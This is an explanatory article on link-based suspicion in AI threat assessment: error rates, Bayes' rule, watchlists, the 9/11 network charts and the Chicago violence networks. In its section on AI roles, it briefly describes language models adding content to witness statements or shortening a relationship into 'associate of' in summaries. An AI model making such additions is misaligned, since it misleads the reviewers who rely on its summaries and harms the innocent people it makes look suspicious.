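# Guilt by association in AI threat assessment: how link-based suspicion errs, and how to test and limit it

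## What link-based suspicion is and how its errors are counted

In threat assessment, guilt by association means judging a person more likely to be a threat because of a link to someone else, without evidence of the person's own conduct. A link is any recorded relation between two people or accounts, such as a call, a payment, a shared address or a joint arrest. Investigators charted who knew whom long before they had computers. Software can now draw these charts for millions of people at once, and artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly turns them into scores, written assessments and automatic decisions. The method finds some real offenders, but it also picks up innocent people who live near them, work with them or are related to them.

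In an invented case, Mara applies for a job at an airport, and the employer sends her name to a screening program. She shares a flat with Jonas, whose brother Emil is on a police list of suspected arms smugglers. The program finds a lease that puts Mara and Jonas at the same address and a family record that links Jonas to Emil. It then flags Mara, marking her for attention or action. Mara has never met Emil, and nothing in her file describes anything she did.

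In the program's data, each person is a point and each record is a line, or link, between two points. Emil is the seed, the person already labeled a threat, and suspicion spreads outward from him. Each step along a link is a hop, so Jonas is one hop from Emil and Mara is two.

This reasoning has some merit. People who are alike tend to have links with one another, which sociologists call homophily, and a smuggler needs suppliers, drivers and buyers. If Emil does smuggle arms, the people around him are probably more likely than strangers to be involved. But people also resemble their friends in language, religion, age and neighbourhood, and they don't choose their brothers. The lease shows only that Mara and Jonas pay rent at the same address.

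Suspicion spreads just as far in real cases. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez (2023), in *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction*, describe Ashraf Maniar, a US citizen who for years could not board flights because of his humanitarian work in Syria and his friendship with a woman whom British police had arrested on terrorism charges. His wife, two hops from the arrested woman, was also placed on the No Fly List, evidently in part because of her relationship with him.

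### Three uses of a link

An investigator can use a link as a lead, which only tells the investigator where to look. *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an entry in the AI inventory of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes a US Customs and Border Protection tool that finds phone numbers and email addresses the agency did not know about. An analyst then compares them with government records in search of derogatory information. *Working together to ensure financial integrity*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the same limited use when it refers to payment patterns that "warrant a second look".

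A link can also serve as evidence, in which case it raises the probability that the person is a threat and stays in the total. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes TITAN, a Microsoft security system that uses links this way. In TITAN, unknown files, internet addresses and other items inherit a reputation from the malicious or benign items they connect to. The paper calls this method "guilt by association".

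Leads and evidence are easy to confuse in a working system. The practical test is what happens when the check finds nothing. If Mara's file closes, the link was a lead. If her score stays up, or if the next program to read her file finds the words "associate of a listed person", the link has become evidence, even if the manual calls it a lead.

Finally, a link can be part of an offence. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and many countries also punish people who knowingly give money or help to a terrorist group. A prosecutor in such a case has to prove something about the accused: that she agreed, or that she paid and knew what she was paying for. The relation to other people matters, but it consists of her own conduct. That puts it outside guilt by association as defined here. Evidence falls inside the definition because the estimate goes up with no conduct behind it. So does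 a lead, in a weaker form, since an investigator who checks Emil's contacts before anyone else is betting that they are likelier than strangers to be threats. (Asking Mara where Emil lives involves no such bet. It treats her as a witness.)

Meta's *Account Integrity* places claims about identity, conduct and association side by side in its grounds for restricting or disabling an account. The company may act against an account because its owner also owns a disabled account, which is a claim about identity, or because the account coordinates within a network of persistent or egregious violators, which is a claim about conduct. It may also act because of an account's "close linkage" with a network of accounts that break the rules. Only this last ground is guilt by association, and the policy does not define how close the linkage must be.

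### Counting the errors

A system that flags people is right when it flags a real threat or passes over an innocent person, and wrong when it flags an innocent person or passes over a real threat. Every error rate in this field is a ratio between counts of some of these four outcomes.

An experiment on bank accounts supplies usable numbers. For the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025), carried out jointly with the Bank of England, researchers generated artificial records for 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions and planted 2,000 money-laundering schemes among them. About 1% of the accounts were illicit. That 1% is the base rate, the share of the whole population that really is a threat of the kind sought. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest, and a model of banks that each watch only their own customers found 44% of the illicit ones. If those shares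 hold for the whole data set, the four counts are these:

| | Illicit accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 7,920 | 10,080 |
| **Not flagged** | 10,080 | 1,771,920 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent people, or here innocent accounts, that the system flags. In the right-hand column, that is 10,080 out of 1,782,000, or about 0.6%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the top row, that is 7,920 out of 18,000, or 44%, so 56% of the flags are wrong. Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags. In the left-hand column, that is also 44%, and the remaining 56% is the miss rate. Precision and recall are equal here only because the models flagged exactly as many accounts as there were illicit ones. A bank that flagged twice as many would probably catch more launderers but also be wrong about a larger share of its flags.

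So the system wrongly flags 0.6% of innocent customers, and 56% of the customers it flags are innocent. A vendor will prefer the first figure and a customer with a frozen account the second, but both are correct because they count the same errors as shares of different groups.

This is why "a 10% error rate" means nothing until someone says 10% of whom. Keep the 1.8 million accounts, 18,000 of them illicit:

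- If the system wrongly flags 10% of innocent accounts, it flags 178,200 of them, nearly ten times the number of launderers.
- If 10% of its flags are wrong and it raises 18,000 flags, it hits 1,800 innocent accounts.
- If it misses 10% of illicit accounts, 1,800 launderers get through, and the figure leaves the number of wrongly flagged customers entirely open.
- If it is wrong about 10% of all accounts, it makes 180,000 mistakes of both kinds together. By this measure a program that never flagged anybody would have an error rate of just 1%.

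The last measure, overall accuracy, is the least trustworthy when threats are rare. A buyer who can get only one thing from a vendor should ask for the four counts, because every rate can be calculated from them.

Freitas and Gharib report that TITAN maintained 99% precision when it helped to disrupt attacks, based on customer feedback and manual review by experts. This means that about one disruption in a hundred was a mistake. Precision does not measure how many attacks the system missed or what share of innocent users it disturbed. It is usually the easiest of these rates to learn, because someone can review the flags. Measuring recall requires knowing about the threats that nobody flagged. The BIS researchers could do this because they had planted the launderers themselves, but a real bank does not know which launderers it has missed.

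Hertha also gives some support to the use of links. A payment system can follow money across all the banks in its network, which no single bank can do. On its own, the payment system's analysis found 39% of illicit accounts, compared with the banks' 44%. But banks that also used its findings caught 12% more illicit accounts than before. In the table above, with the number of flags fixed, that would mean roughly 950 more launderers caught and 950 fewer innocent customers flagged. Better use of links can therefore reduce both kinds of error. However, the gain was measured on simulated schemes that experts designed, and it came from patterns in the flow of money, whereas a shared address is a much cruder kind of link.

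### Who uses links now

The evidence on current use is uneven, and the most secretive users have to be studied from the outside. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) inferred from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements that the AI of intelligence agencies can likely map relationships and identify targets. Border and immigration agencies in the United States are getting faster access to software from the data company Palantir. TechRadar's *Palantir awarded $1 billion DHS contract for AI and data analytics rollout* reports that this software can generate risk assessments and link analyses from travel, financial and enforcement records. British police forces plan to share far more intelligence with each other, and Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that Palantir tools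 now in development will let investigators use AI on mobile phone data, including call logs and contact lists, which directly record links between people. There is little public evidence on military use, but Duncan's *AI in intelligence is a threat to global and African security* (2025) warned of AI that selects military targets, as a system called Lavender reportedly did for the Israeli army in Gaza.

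Commercial users are more open. The Wolfsberg Group (2025), an association of large banks, said that financial institutions are increasingly using AI to monitor for suspicious activity. A consultancy's summary, Comsure Group's *The Wolfsberg Group's Second Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity*, gives the example of network analysis that uncovers "hidden relationships". Google warns app developers that when it terminates one developer account, it also permanently suspends any related ones. Microsoft has built TITAN into a security product that hundreds of thousands of organisations use, and the system identifies millions of high-risk items a week.

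Government use of AI is growing quickly. The US Justice Department listed 315 AI entries for 2025, 31% more than a year earlier, and the FBI doubled its number of applications, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Not all of these involve links, and the department withheld some entries. Measurement of errors has not kept up. Microsoft and the BIS have published error figures for their systems, but Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez found in 2023 that DHS had never carried out a public empirical evaluation of the Automated Targeting System, which it uses to assess travellers, so outsiders can learn less about mistakes in stopping people at the border than about mistakes in disabling computer accounts.

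### What the AI system does

An AI system can play three roles in threat assessment, and they call for different checks. It may score people and leave the decision to an official. US immigration authorities use a "Hurricane Score", which predicts whether a non-citizen under supervision will fail to comply with check-in requirements. Officers may consider it among many other factors when they review the level of supervision (Hendrix 2026, *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*). The Department of Homeland Security does not tell the person or their lawyer the result (Tech Policy Press, *Five Findings from an Analysis*). The score concerns compliance rather than danger, but a threat score would reach an official in much the same way.

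In the second role, the system writes the assessment that a human reads. Since May 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has run incoming tips through a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model writes a short summary of each tip and recommends a case category, and analysts get the summary before they review the details, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. An error in a summary is harder to spot than a wrong score because it reads like ordinary prose. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, identified 15 police tasks that language models could take on and 17 risks that come with them. In one example, a model adds content to a witness statement, which makes a weak case look stronger, and prosecutors charge someone they otherwise would not have charged. If the defence discovers such an addition in a strong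 case, the witness loses credibility and a case that should go ahead may collapse. Shortening "shares an address with the brother of" to "associate of" in a summary would be enough to make Mara look much more suspicious.

In the third role, the system acts by itself. Freitas and Gharib write that "disrupted" in Microsoft's product can mean, for example, that a user was disabled. Meta says it uses both automated and manual systems to restrict and remove accounts. Language-model agents, which search records and take actions in sequence, can combine all three roles in a single run.

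Official safeguards tend to treat the first two roles as harmless because a person reviews the output before a decision is made. The DHS Privacy Office (2008) assured Congress that none of the department's programs made decisions about individuals solely on the basis of data mining, and the department's 2025 entry for the border tool contains nearly the same assurance. Under current US rules, according to FedScoop, an AI use is high-impact and needs extra risk management when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Just Security points out that an important factor can be a principal basis without being the main one. Yet in an earlier inventory DHS appeared to treat many tools as having no impact on rights simply because a human reviewed the output. In the 2025 inventory, by Hendrix's count, the department presumed 49 of its 238 AI uses to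 be high-impact but then decided they were not. The tip-processing model is in the category below, labelled simply "not high-impact".

Whether the reviewer adds any protection depends on what they can see. An official who finds the lease in Mara's file can see how weak the connection is, but one who gets only a score of 83, or a sentence about an associate, has little basis for disagreeing. An auditor can follow a single flag from start to finish and check whether the underlying record ever appears on the reviewer's screen.

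## Working out how much a link can tell when threats are rare

An official who can see the lease in Mara's file still has to decide how much weight to give it. Intuition is a poor guide, because a link to a smuggler looks sinister and the official doesn't see the many innocent people with similar links. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, accounts for both the link and those innocent people.

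The rule is simplest with odds. If one person in five is a threat, the odds are 1 to 4, or one threat for every four innocent people. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among threats than among innocent people. Suppose half of all arms smugglers share a home with another smuggler's relative, and one innocent person in a hundred does. The ratio for Mara's lease is then 50. If the odds that she is a smuggler started at 1 to 10,000, the lease raises them to 1 to 200, and she is still almost certainly innocent.

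Lift, a closely related figure, is how many times more likely a linked person is to be a threat than a person drawn at random. It equals precision divided by the base rate, and when threats are rare it is close to the likelihood ratio. Lift is easy to misuse because a high value can sound damning even when the probability is small. A lift of 50 means a 0.25% probability that a linked person is a threat if the base rate is 1 in 20,000, and an 83% probability if the base rate is 1 in 60.

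### Twenty known members and everyone they know

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people, 100 belong to a violent group. The police know 20 of them and use those 20 as seeds to look for the other 80. Each member has 150 contacts, 5 of whom are fellow members. The simplest rule is to flag every contact of the 20.

Each hidden member has 5 contacts among the other 99 members, 20 of whom are seeds. The chance that none of the 5 is a seed is 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 × 75/95, or about 31.5%. The rule therefore reaches 68.5% of hidden members, about 55 of the 80. It also reaches each seed's 145 innocent contacts, about 2,900 people in total if those contacts are scattered at random through the city and so hardly overlap.

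The false positive rate is about 0.29%, but precision is only about 1.9%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before considering links, there are 80 hidden members and 999,900 innocent people, so the odds that a person is a member are about 1 to 12,500. The link is about 237 times more common among hidden members (68.5% against 0.29%), which brings the odds for a linked person to 1 to 53. The lift is about 230, meaning a linked person is about 230 times more likely to be a member than someone picked at random. That is a very strong association by the standards of social science, but the link would have to be 12,500 times more common among members for a flagged person to be as likely guilty as innocent.

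The figure of 55 also depends on the seeds being spread evenly through the group. If the police found the 20 seeds by arresting complete cells, most of the seeds' links to other members would lead to people already in custody, and the search would find far fewer new members.

### Asking for a second link

The obvious remedy is to flag only people with links to at least two seeds. About 21 of the 80 hidden members have that many links. If the innocent contacts are scattered at random, only about 4 innocent people do, so precision rises to 84%. However, the search now misses 59 hidden members instead of 25.

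But members share more contacts than they would by chance. Two members who are brothers have the same parents and cousins. Members who worship together know the same priest or imam, and those who work on the same building site know the same foreman. Suppose a tenth of the innocent contacts know two seeds for reasons like these. The 2,900 links then belong to about 2,640 people, 264 of whom have two links.

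| Rule | Hidden members flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any link to a seed | 55 | 2,900 | 1.9% |
| Two links, innocent contacts scattered at random | 21 | 4 | 84% |
| Two links, a tenth of innocent contacts shared | 21 | 264 | 7% |

Requiring a second link multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a threat by about 280 if innocent people's links are scattered at random, but only by about 4 if the seeds share contacts. Two links are independent when an innocent person who has one is no more likely than anyone else to have the other. A cousin of one brother is automatically a cousin of the other, so the second link adds no information. Counting links helps only to the extent that they are independent. Even a small overlap greatly reduces precision, which would fall to 50% if just 21 innocent people, fewer than one in a hundred of the contacts, knew two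 seeds.

This mistake can easily go unnoticed in a program. If the program treats the links as independent and multiplies 237 by 237, it will report a probability of about 82% for everyone with two links. In the city with shared contacts, the true probability is 7%.

An analyst can check for overlap without knowing who is innocent. If links were scattered at random, about 25 people would have two. If the search returns 285, either the group is much larger than the police believe or the contacts overlap for ordinary reasons. To find out which, the analyst can pick 20 residents who are not suspects, from the same streets and workplaces as the seeds, and count how many people know two of them. If that search also returns a couple of hundred names, the overlap comes from ordinary life in that part of town.

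### Why the search keeps finding shopkeepers

Choosing people by following links favors those with many contacts. A search that follows links at random reaches someone with 300 contacts a hundred times as often as someone with 3, because a hundred times as many links lead to them. As a result, people's contacts have more contacts, on average, than people in general do, which is known as the friendship paradox.

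The size of the effect depends on how much people differ in their number of links. For people reached by following a randomly chosen link, the average number of links is the average across everyone plus the variance divided by that average. Netzschleuder's *terrorists_911* (2020), an entry in an online catalogue of network data, gives the figures for a chart of 62 people around the September 11 hijackers. They have 4.9 links each on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so following a link leads to someone with about 8.2 links on average (4.9 + 16/4.9).

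Suppose that 1% of innocent people in the invented city have ten times as many contacts as everyone else. They would receive about 9% of the flags on innocent people under the one-link rule and about half under the two-link rule, because the chance of two accidental links grows roughly with the square of the number of contacts. The stricter rule therefore protects most people very well, but well-connected people much less.

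These people are shopkeepers, clergy, journalists and lawyers. A shopkeeper knows two members of the group because both buy bread from the shop. Defence lawyers and crime reporters are in a worse position because part of their work is talking to suspects. SKYNET, a US program that scored mobile-phone users in Pakistan, gave a high score to an Al Jazeera bureau chief. A program can partly correct for this by using the share of a person's contacts who are seeds instead of the number. Two seeds among 1,500 contacts is a smaller share than one among 150. But the same correction also hides a member of the group who runs a shop.

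### Whether a search from a known suspect escapes the problem

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, distinguished two ways of searching data. A subject-based search starts from a known suspect and follows links outward. A pattern-based search, which they called predictive data mining, looks through everybody's records for behaviour that resembles a terrorist's. They thought a subject-based search could have exposed the September 11 plot, but that pattern-based searches would not work.

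They gave two reasons. The first is the base rate, which they illustrated with a medical test that detects a disease in 99% of people who have it and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, screening 300 million people finds 297,000 patients and sends nearly 3 million healthy people for a biopsy. The second is a shortage of examples. Fraud models learn from many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks are few and each is planned differently, so models have no stable pattern to learn.

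Jonas and Harper also described a trial of pattern searching. After September 11, the owner of a data company called Seisint searched for people in America with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 names, 5 of them hijackers. Jonas and Harper saw this as a failure, since more than 99% of the names were wrong even though he already knew who the attackers were and how they had worked. Yet the lift was about 66,000, meaning that hijackers were that many times more common on the list than in a population of 300 million. A defender could add that the FBI had the capacity to look into 1,200 people. But he got that lift by fitting a profile to an attack that had already happened, and the next group of attackers might not fit it at all.

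The city example partly supports Jonas and Harper's distinction between pattern searches and searches from known suspects. A pattern search as accurate as the medical test would flag 79 of the hidden members and about 10,000 innocent people, a precision of 0.8%. Following every link from the known suspects has a precision of 1.9% and needs no model of what a terrorist's purchases look like. But most of the people it flags are still innocent, because members are so rare, and Jonas and Harper gave no error rate for it.

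The larger gain comes from following the links first and then applying the 99% test. If investigators test only the 2,950 or so contacts of the seeds, they flag 54 members and 29 innocent people, and precision rises to 65%. Jonas and Harper allowed for this when they made an exception for data already known to contain a high share of real terrorist information. Their example of a sound reason to investigate someone similarly combines two facts about what a man did with one about al-Qaeda's plans: an informant reports that he visited Afghanistan in June 2001, business records show that he later trained as a scuba diver, and al-Qaeda is planning to have divers mine cruise ships.

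Critics were making the base-rate argument at least three years before Jonas and Harper's paper appeared. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery warned that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could wrongly identify 3 million citizens a year, and *Scientific American* made a similar estimate. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) replied in *Information Awareness* that these critics were imagining a naive system that judges each person alone, answers only yes or no, and does so once. They argued that a realistic system would rank people, use the relations between them and go over the data several times.

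They simulated such a system with 1,000 groups of five people, since most of the September 11 hijacking teams had five members, and made 2% of the groups terrorist cells. Each person had four links, each with a 50% chance of staying inside the group. In the first pass, the program gave everyone a noisy score, with terrorists scoring 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. In the second, it replaced each score with the average for that person and everyone linked to them. Averaging lowers an innocent person's unusually high score, because their neighbours usually have ordinary scores, while accomplices' scores raise that of a terrorist who scored unremarkably. The second pass did better than the first wherever the researchers set the threshold.

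A rough calculation from the paper's settings suggests that averaging widens the gap between terrorists and innocent people from 1.5 to about 2.1 standard deviations. With a threshold that catches half of the terrorists, the false positive rate falls from 6.7% to 1.7%, and precision rises from about 13% to 37%. These precision figures are for a population in which 2% of people are terrorists. The real share in the United States is below one in 10,000, even on extremely high estimates, according to the paper. At one in 10,000, the same improvement raises precision from 0.07% to 0.3%.

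The result also depends on whom terrorists know. In the simulation, about half of their links went to other terrorists. In the city, only 5 of a member's 150 contacts are other members, so averaging mixes the member's score with mostly innocent people's scores. This shrinks the gap between members' and innocent people's scores from 1.5 standard deviations to about 0.7, and at the same recall the false positive rate rises from 6.7% to 23%. Plain averaging would help only if each member knew at least 12 others. A program could do much better by using only close ties. If a member's 15 closest contacts included the same 5 members, the gap would widen to about 2.2 standard deviations.

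Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that their model offers almost no advantage against people who act alone, and that conspirators can defeat it by avoiding contact or creating misleading records. They also assumed that the errors of the first pass were unrelated to the links, which they called "almost certainly false" in many cases. If the program flags people for sending money to a certain country, it will probably be wrong about a whole family of migrants at once. Averaging then reinforces the mistake, because every neighbour has a high score too. The same problem of shared contacts affects the two-step search. The 65% holds only if the test uses something that the seeds do not share with their innocent contacts, which rules out language, religion and neighbourhood.

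The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. Jensen and colleagues also tested a version that collected links only around the 2% of people with the highest first scores. It did less well, but it needed the complete records of only about 10% of the population. Jonas and Harper suspected that loose definitions of "data mining" were dividing people who largely agreed. Taipale (2007), who defended predictive tools in testimony to the US Senate, also began his answer to their paper with definitions. The camps still disagree about whether anyone can write a useful first score with so few attacks to learn from. Jonas and Harper have the stronger argument there, because an agency has to find the gap of 1.5 standard deviations that a simulation can assume.

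### The September 11 charts

The strongest case for following links is the one Jonas and Harper used. In January 2000, US intelligence spotted Khalid al-Mihdhar at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and then lost him in Bangkok. On 15 January he and Nawaf al-Hazmi arrived in Los Angeles, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms*. The authorities did not put the two men on a State Department watchlist until 24 August 2001. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case.

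Both men had been living under their own names, and Nawaf al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. The records that Jonas and Harper collected link these two to five more hijackers in one hop. Salem al-Hazmi booked his ticket with the same address and credit card as Nawaf. Ahmed al-Nami applied for an identity card with an address that Nawaf and Saeed al-Ghamdi also used. Hani Hanjour and Majed Moqed shared a motel room in Maryland with the two wanted men and Salem. Other records connect Mohamed Atta to several more hijackers through a frequent-flyer number, a credit card and a phone number.

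*Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (Krebs, 2002) contains the best-known chart of these connections. Krebs, a consultant who normally mapped relationships inside companies, used newspaper reports to map 37 people, the 19 hijackers and 18 others. Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the two men on the watchlist, had the highest score for betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. He was therefore about as good a starting point as the plot offered.

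The objection is that Krebs drew the chart in hindsight, starting after the hijackers' names were public and adding people as the newspapers mentioned them. Someone who had sold al-Hazmi a car or sat next to him in a language class would appear on the chart only if investigators took an interest. This is like charting the city's 55 members and leaving out most of the 2,900 innocent contacts. Krebs also reported that several widely publicised stories about a cell in Detroit were found to be false within a week.

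The chart includes at least one man whose links were misleading. Lotfi Raissi, an Algerian pilot living in London, had five contacts on it, one more than al-Mihdhar. He also scored higher than al-Mihdhar on betweenness and on closeness, which measures how few steps separate a person from everyone else. British police had arrested Raissi ten days after the attacks on suspicion of being the hijackers' chief instructor. Amnesty International's *Court win for man wrongly accused of terrorism* (2008) reported that he spent five months in a high-security prison while the United States sought his extradition on minor charges unconnected with terrorism. Nobody ever charged him with a terrorist offence. The Independent's *Man accused of training 9/11 bombers set for 'significant' compensation payout* reported that the Court of Appeal cleared him of any involvement and that the government agreed two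 years later to compensate him.

These rankings are also unstable. A few weeks later, Krebs published a larger version of the chart in *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks*. Al-Mihdhar now had more contacts than Raissi, though Raissi still scored higher on the other two measures, and Atta had replaced al-Hazmi at the top for betweenness. The rankings changed because Krebs had read more news, not because the men had done anything in the meantime. He warned that one new conspirator or link could change who ranked highest.

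The two men were already suspects before the attacks, though, because of what they had done and whom they had met, so the choice to start with them does not rest entirely on hindsight. US intelligence had connected them with the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa. If each had 150 contacts, the search would have covered at most 300 people, including the five hijackers in those records. Its precision would have been about 1.7%, close to the figure for the city, but a handful of agents could have checked 300 people. The hijackers reportedly kept to themselves, so they may have had far fewer contacts. With 15 contacts each, precision would have been about 17%.

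But the same secrecy makes it harder to find everyone in a plot by following links. When Krebs charted only the ties that the hijackers had formed by living and learning together, the average distance between two of them was 4.75 hops, and many who boarded the same plane were more than two hops apart. In the city, a second hop from the seeds would reach about a third of the population if contacts were scattered at random. Jonas and Harper called it "Monday morning quarterbacking" to suppose that a proper investigation would have caught all 19 hijackers. They argued only that catching the right few might have stopped the attack.

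So September 11 supports a narrow use of links, in which investigators start with people already suspected for their own conduct and look for suspicious conduct among the people linked to them. It does not provide an error rate. To get one, someone would have to take everyone else on the watchlist in August 2001, trace the people who shared their homes or credit cards in the same way, and count how many of those people were plotting anything.

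### Gunshot victims in Chicago

Better evidence on lift comes from a setting where the bad outcome is common enough to count. *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence* (Green, Horel and Papachristos, 2017) used Chicago arrest records from 2006 to 2014 to link people whom the police had arrested together. In the largest connected network, 9,773 of the 138,163 people (7%) were shot during that period. Among people with a close associate who was a victim, the figure was almost 18% (Medical Xpress, 2017), a lift of about 2.5.

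A lift of 2.5 in the Chicago network gives a precision of 18%, while a lift of 230 in the city gives only 1.9%, because the base rates differ. Everyone in the Chicago network had an arrest record, and one in 14 became a victim. In the city, where one person in 12,500 is a hidden member, a lift of 2.5 would give a precision of 0.02%.

The researchers also tested whether links improve prediction. For each day, three models flagged the 1% of the network at highest risk. A random 1% would contain about 1% of the victims. The model based on demographics captured 4.3%, the one based on links to recent victims captured 5.3%, and the one that combined the two captured 6.5%. So the links added information beyond demographics such as age and sex, but even the combined model is a weak basis for acting against anyone. If it flagged about 1,400 people every day for eight or nine years, 728 of those daily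 flags were correct, or about one in 6,000.

Green and colleagues attributed 63% of the shootings to social contagion, meaning that violence spreads from one person to another through their relationships. This is the most debatable part of the study, because homophily, dangerous streets and long-running feuds can also produce clusters of victims, and these causes are hard to distinguish using statistics alone. Lift does not depend on the cause, since it measures how often linked people share an outcome. The cause matters more when someone wants to intervene, because separating two friends does not make a dangerous street safer for either of them.

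A more serious limit for threat assessment is that the study predicted who would be shot and, as Green told Communications of the ACM, did not model who was shooting. Green and colleagues wanted the results used to bring social services to potential victims, and expressly opposed using them to increase police surveillance. They also warned that "heat lists" of people at risk, such as the one Chicago's police kept, reproduce past bias in policing. The study's own links have a similar weakness, because an offence two people committed together appears in the data only if the police arrested them both for it.

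Evidence about people who use guns is thinner. *Social-Ecological Predictors of Violent Firearm Use Among Youth* (2026) surveyed 1,126 students at four high schools in the southeastern United States, and 11.2% of them reported having used a firearm against someone. Notable factors associated with this included having a friend who had committed a violent crime and having a friend or relative who had been injured or killed by violence. This fits the idea that links also carry some information about offenders. However, the students reported on themselves at a single point in time, and their schools were all in one county.

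Links to violence are also common among people who are no threat to anyone. Kravitz-Wirtz and Aubel (2026), in *Socially proximate firearm violence across the life course*, surveyed 3,531 adults in California and found that 20.7% personally knew someone who had been intentionally shot. Among Black Californians, the estimated share reached 51.3% by age 45.

Such figures limit lift. Even if every threat has a link, the link's lift cannot exceed one divided by the share of the population that has it. For knowing a gunshot victim, the limit is 1 divided by 0.207, or just under 5. Among Black Californians aged 45, it is less than 2. A buyer can do this calculation before seeing any of a vendor's results. The buyer needs a survey or a sample of ordinary records to learn how many people have the link, and a rough idea of the base rate. In the city, a single link could reach a precision of 50% only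 if no more than 160 of the million residents had it. Having a phone number in common with a suspect's contact list will never be that rare, but sharing his credit card might be.

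## Checking the starting list

The calculations for the invented city assumed that all 20 seeds belonged to the violent group. If the police are wrong about five of them, the search flags those five people's contacts, about 750 in total and almost all innocent, for knowing somebody who did nothing. The other 15 seeds lead to about 48 of the 85 hidden members, and precision falls from 1.9% to 1.6%. The drop looks small only because precision was already so low. Interpreting the links better would not help those 750 people, because the mistake is in the starting list.

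Wrongly listed people do more damage when they were listed because of a link to someone already on the list. Suppose instead that the police are right about all 20 seeds but also list one innocent brother of each, and that each pair of brothers has 50 innocent contacts in common. About 1,000 innocent people now know two people on the list. The precision of the two-link rule falls to about 2%, from 84% when innocent contacts were scattered at random, even though nobody has met anyone new. The program counts knowing both brothers as two pieces of evidence, although the second brother is on the list only because he is related to the first.

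### How a name enters the US terrorist watchlist

The US terrorist watchlist is one of the best documented seed lists, although much about it remains secret. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it included more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* cites press reports of about 2 million at the end of 2023. The larger figure may count identities rather than people, since one person can appear under several names. In 2008 the list averaged just over two records per person.

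The National Counterterrorism Center's *Watchlisting Guidance* (2013) sets out the rules in detail. It calls for its own review at least every two years, so some of the wording has probably changed. But the main steps are the same in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

First, an intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates someone. Nominations involving international terrorism go to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database called TIDE. Analysts there decide whether the information relates to terrorism. The FBI handles purely domestic cases. An analyst at the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, then checks whether the record identifies the person well enough and meets the standard of "reasonable suspicion". If it does, the center sends the record to the systems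 that border officers, visa officials, airport screeners and local police use.

Reasonable suspicion means that specific information, together with rational inferences from it, supports the conclusion that the person has knowingly taken part in, prepared for or aided terrorism. This requires more than a hunch but not "concrete facts". In many cases the nomination must describe an activity. For example, a report that a man supplies al-Qaeda operatives with false travel documents qualifies, but one that only calls him a "supporter" does not. If reasonable people could disagree about a record, the agency should send it on for review.

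One uncorroborated source can be enough to put someone on a watchlist. The American Civil Liberties Union objects in *Watchlisting Guidance Takeaways* that agencies may therefore list people on information they doubt, perhaps a single social media post or an anonymous letter. This is the weakest case the rules allow, and agencies must still assess the source's credibility. Nominations of US citizens and permanent residents also need a source of known reliability or some further support.

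### Relatives, associates and the circle

The 2013 rules treat people around a known or suspected terrorist differently depending on the relationship:

| Relationship | What a record needs | Where the record goes |
|---|---|---|
| Associate | Details of the relationship that support reasonable suspicion of the associate's own conduct | The full watchlist |
| Non-citizen spouse, or unmarried child under 21, of a non-citizen | The family tie, if the suspect's terrorist activity bars him from the country | Visa, immigration and border screening |
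| Parent, brother or sister | The family tie | TIDE only, for analysis |
| Non-citizen with a defined relationship but unknown involvement | The relationship | Visa, immigration and border screening |

For associates, the rules call for evidence of conduct and for the agency to describe what the original suspect did. They also exclude neutral dealings such as cleaning, repairs and deliveries. But a link can still replace evidence of conduct, because an analyst may infer suspicion from how often and how long two people have been in contact, or from a close relationship that "reasonably suggests" knowing involvement. The rules' examples of suspicious behaviour even include repeated contact with people who teach an extremist ideology.

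Suppose an agency lists a man as a suspected terrorist for forging passports, then lists a friend who sees him every week. The friend is now a suspected terrorist too, so the rule on associates applies to the friend's own contacts. When an analyst considers someone who shares an office with the friend, the file may mention only an "associate of a suspected terrorist", even though the forgery is two links away and nobody in the office has seen a forged passport. If the agency lists the office mate, a program may then treat that listing as new evidence against the friend. A reviewer can break this circle by insisting on reading what the friend did, which a program can't do if it receives only names.

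The last row of the table covers people who do not meet the standard of reasonable suspicion. The ACLU's *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2013) warned that the association in such cases "may be wholly innocent". GAO describes a subset of the watchlist that still includes people who fall below the standard but are connected to known or suspected terrorists. Under the 2013 rules, these records were shared only to support immigration and visa screening. By 2025 airport security also received them for other checks, and US citizens in the subset could lose access to faster screening.

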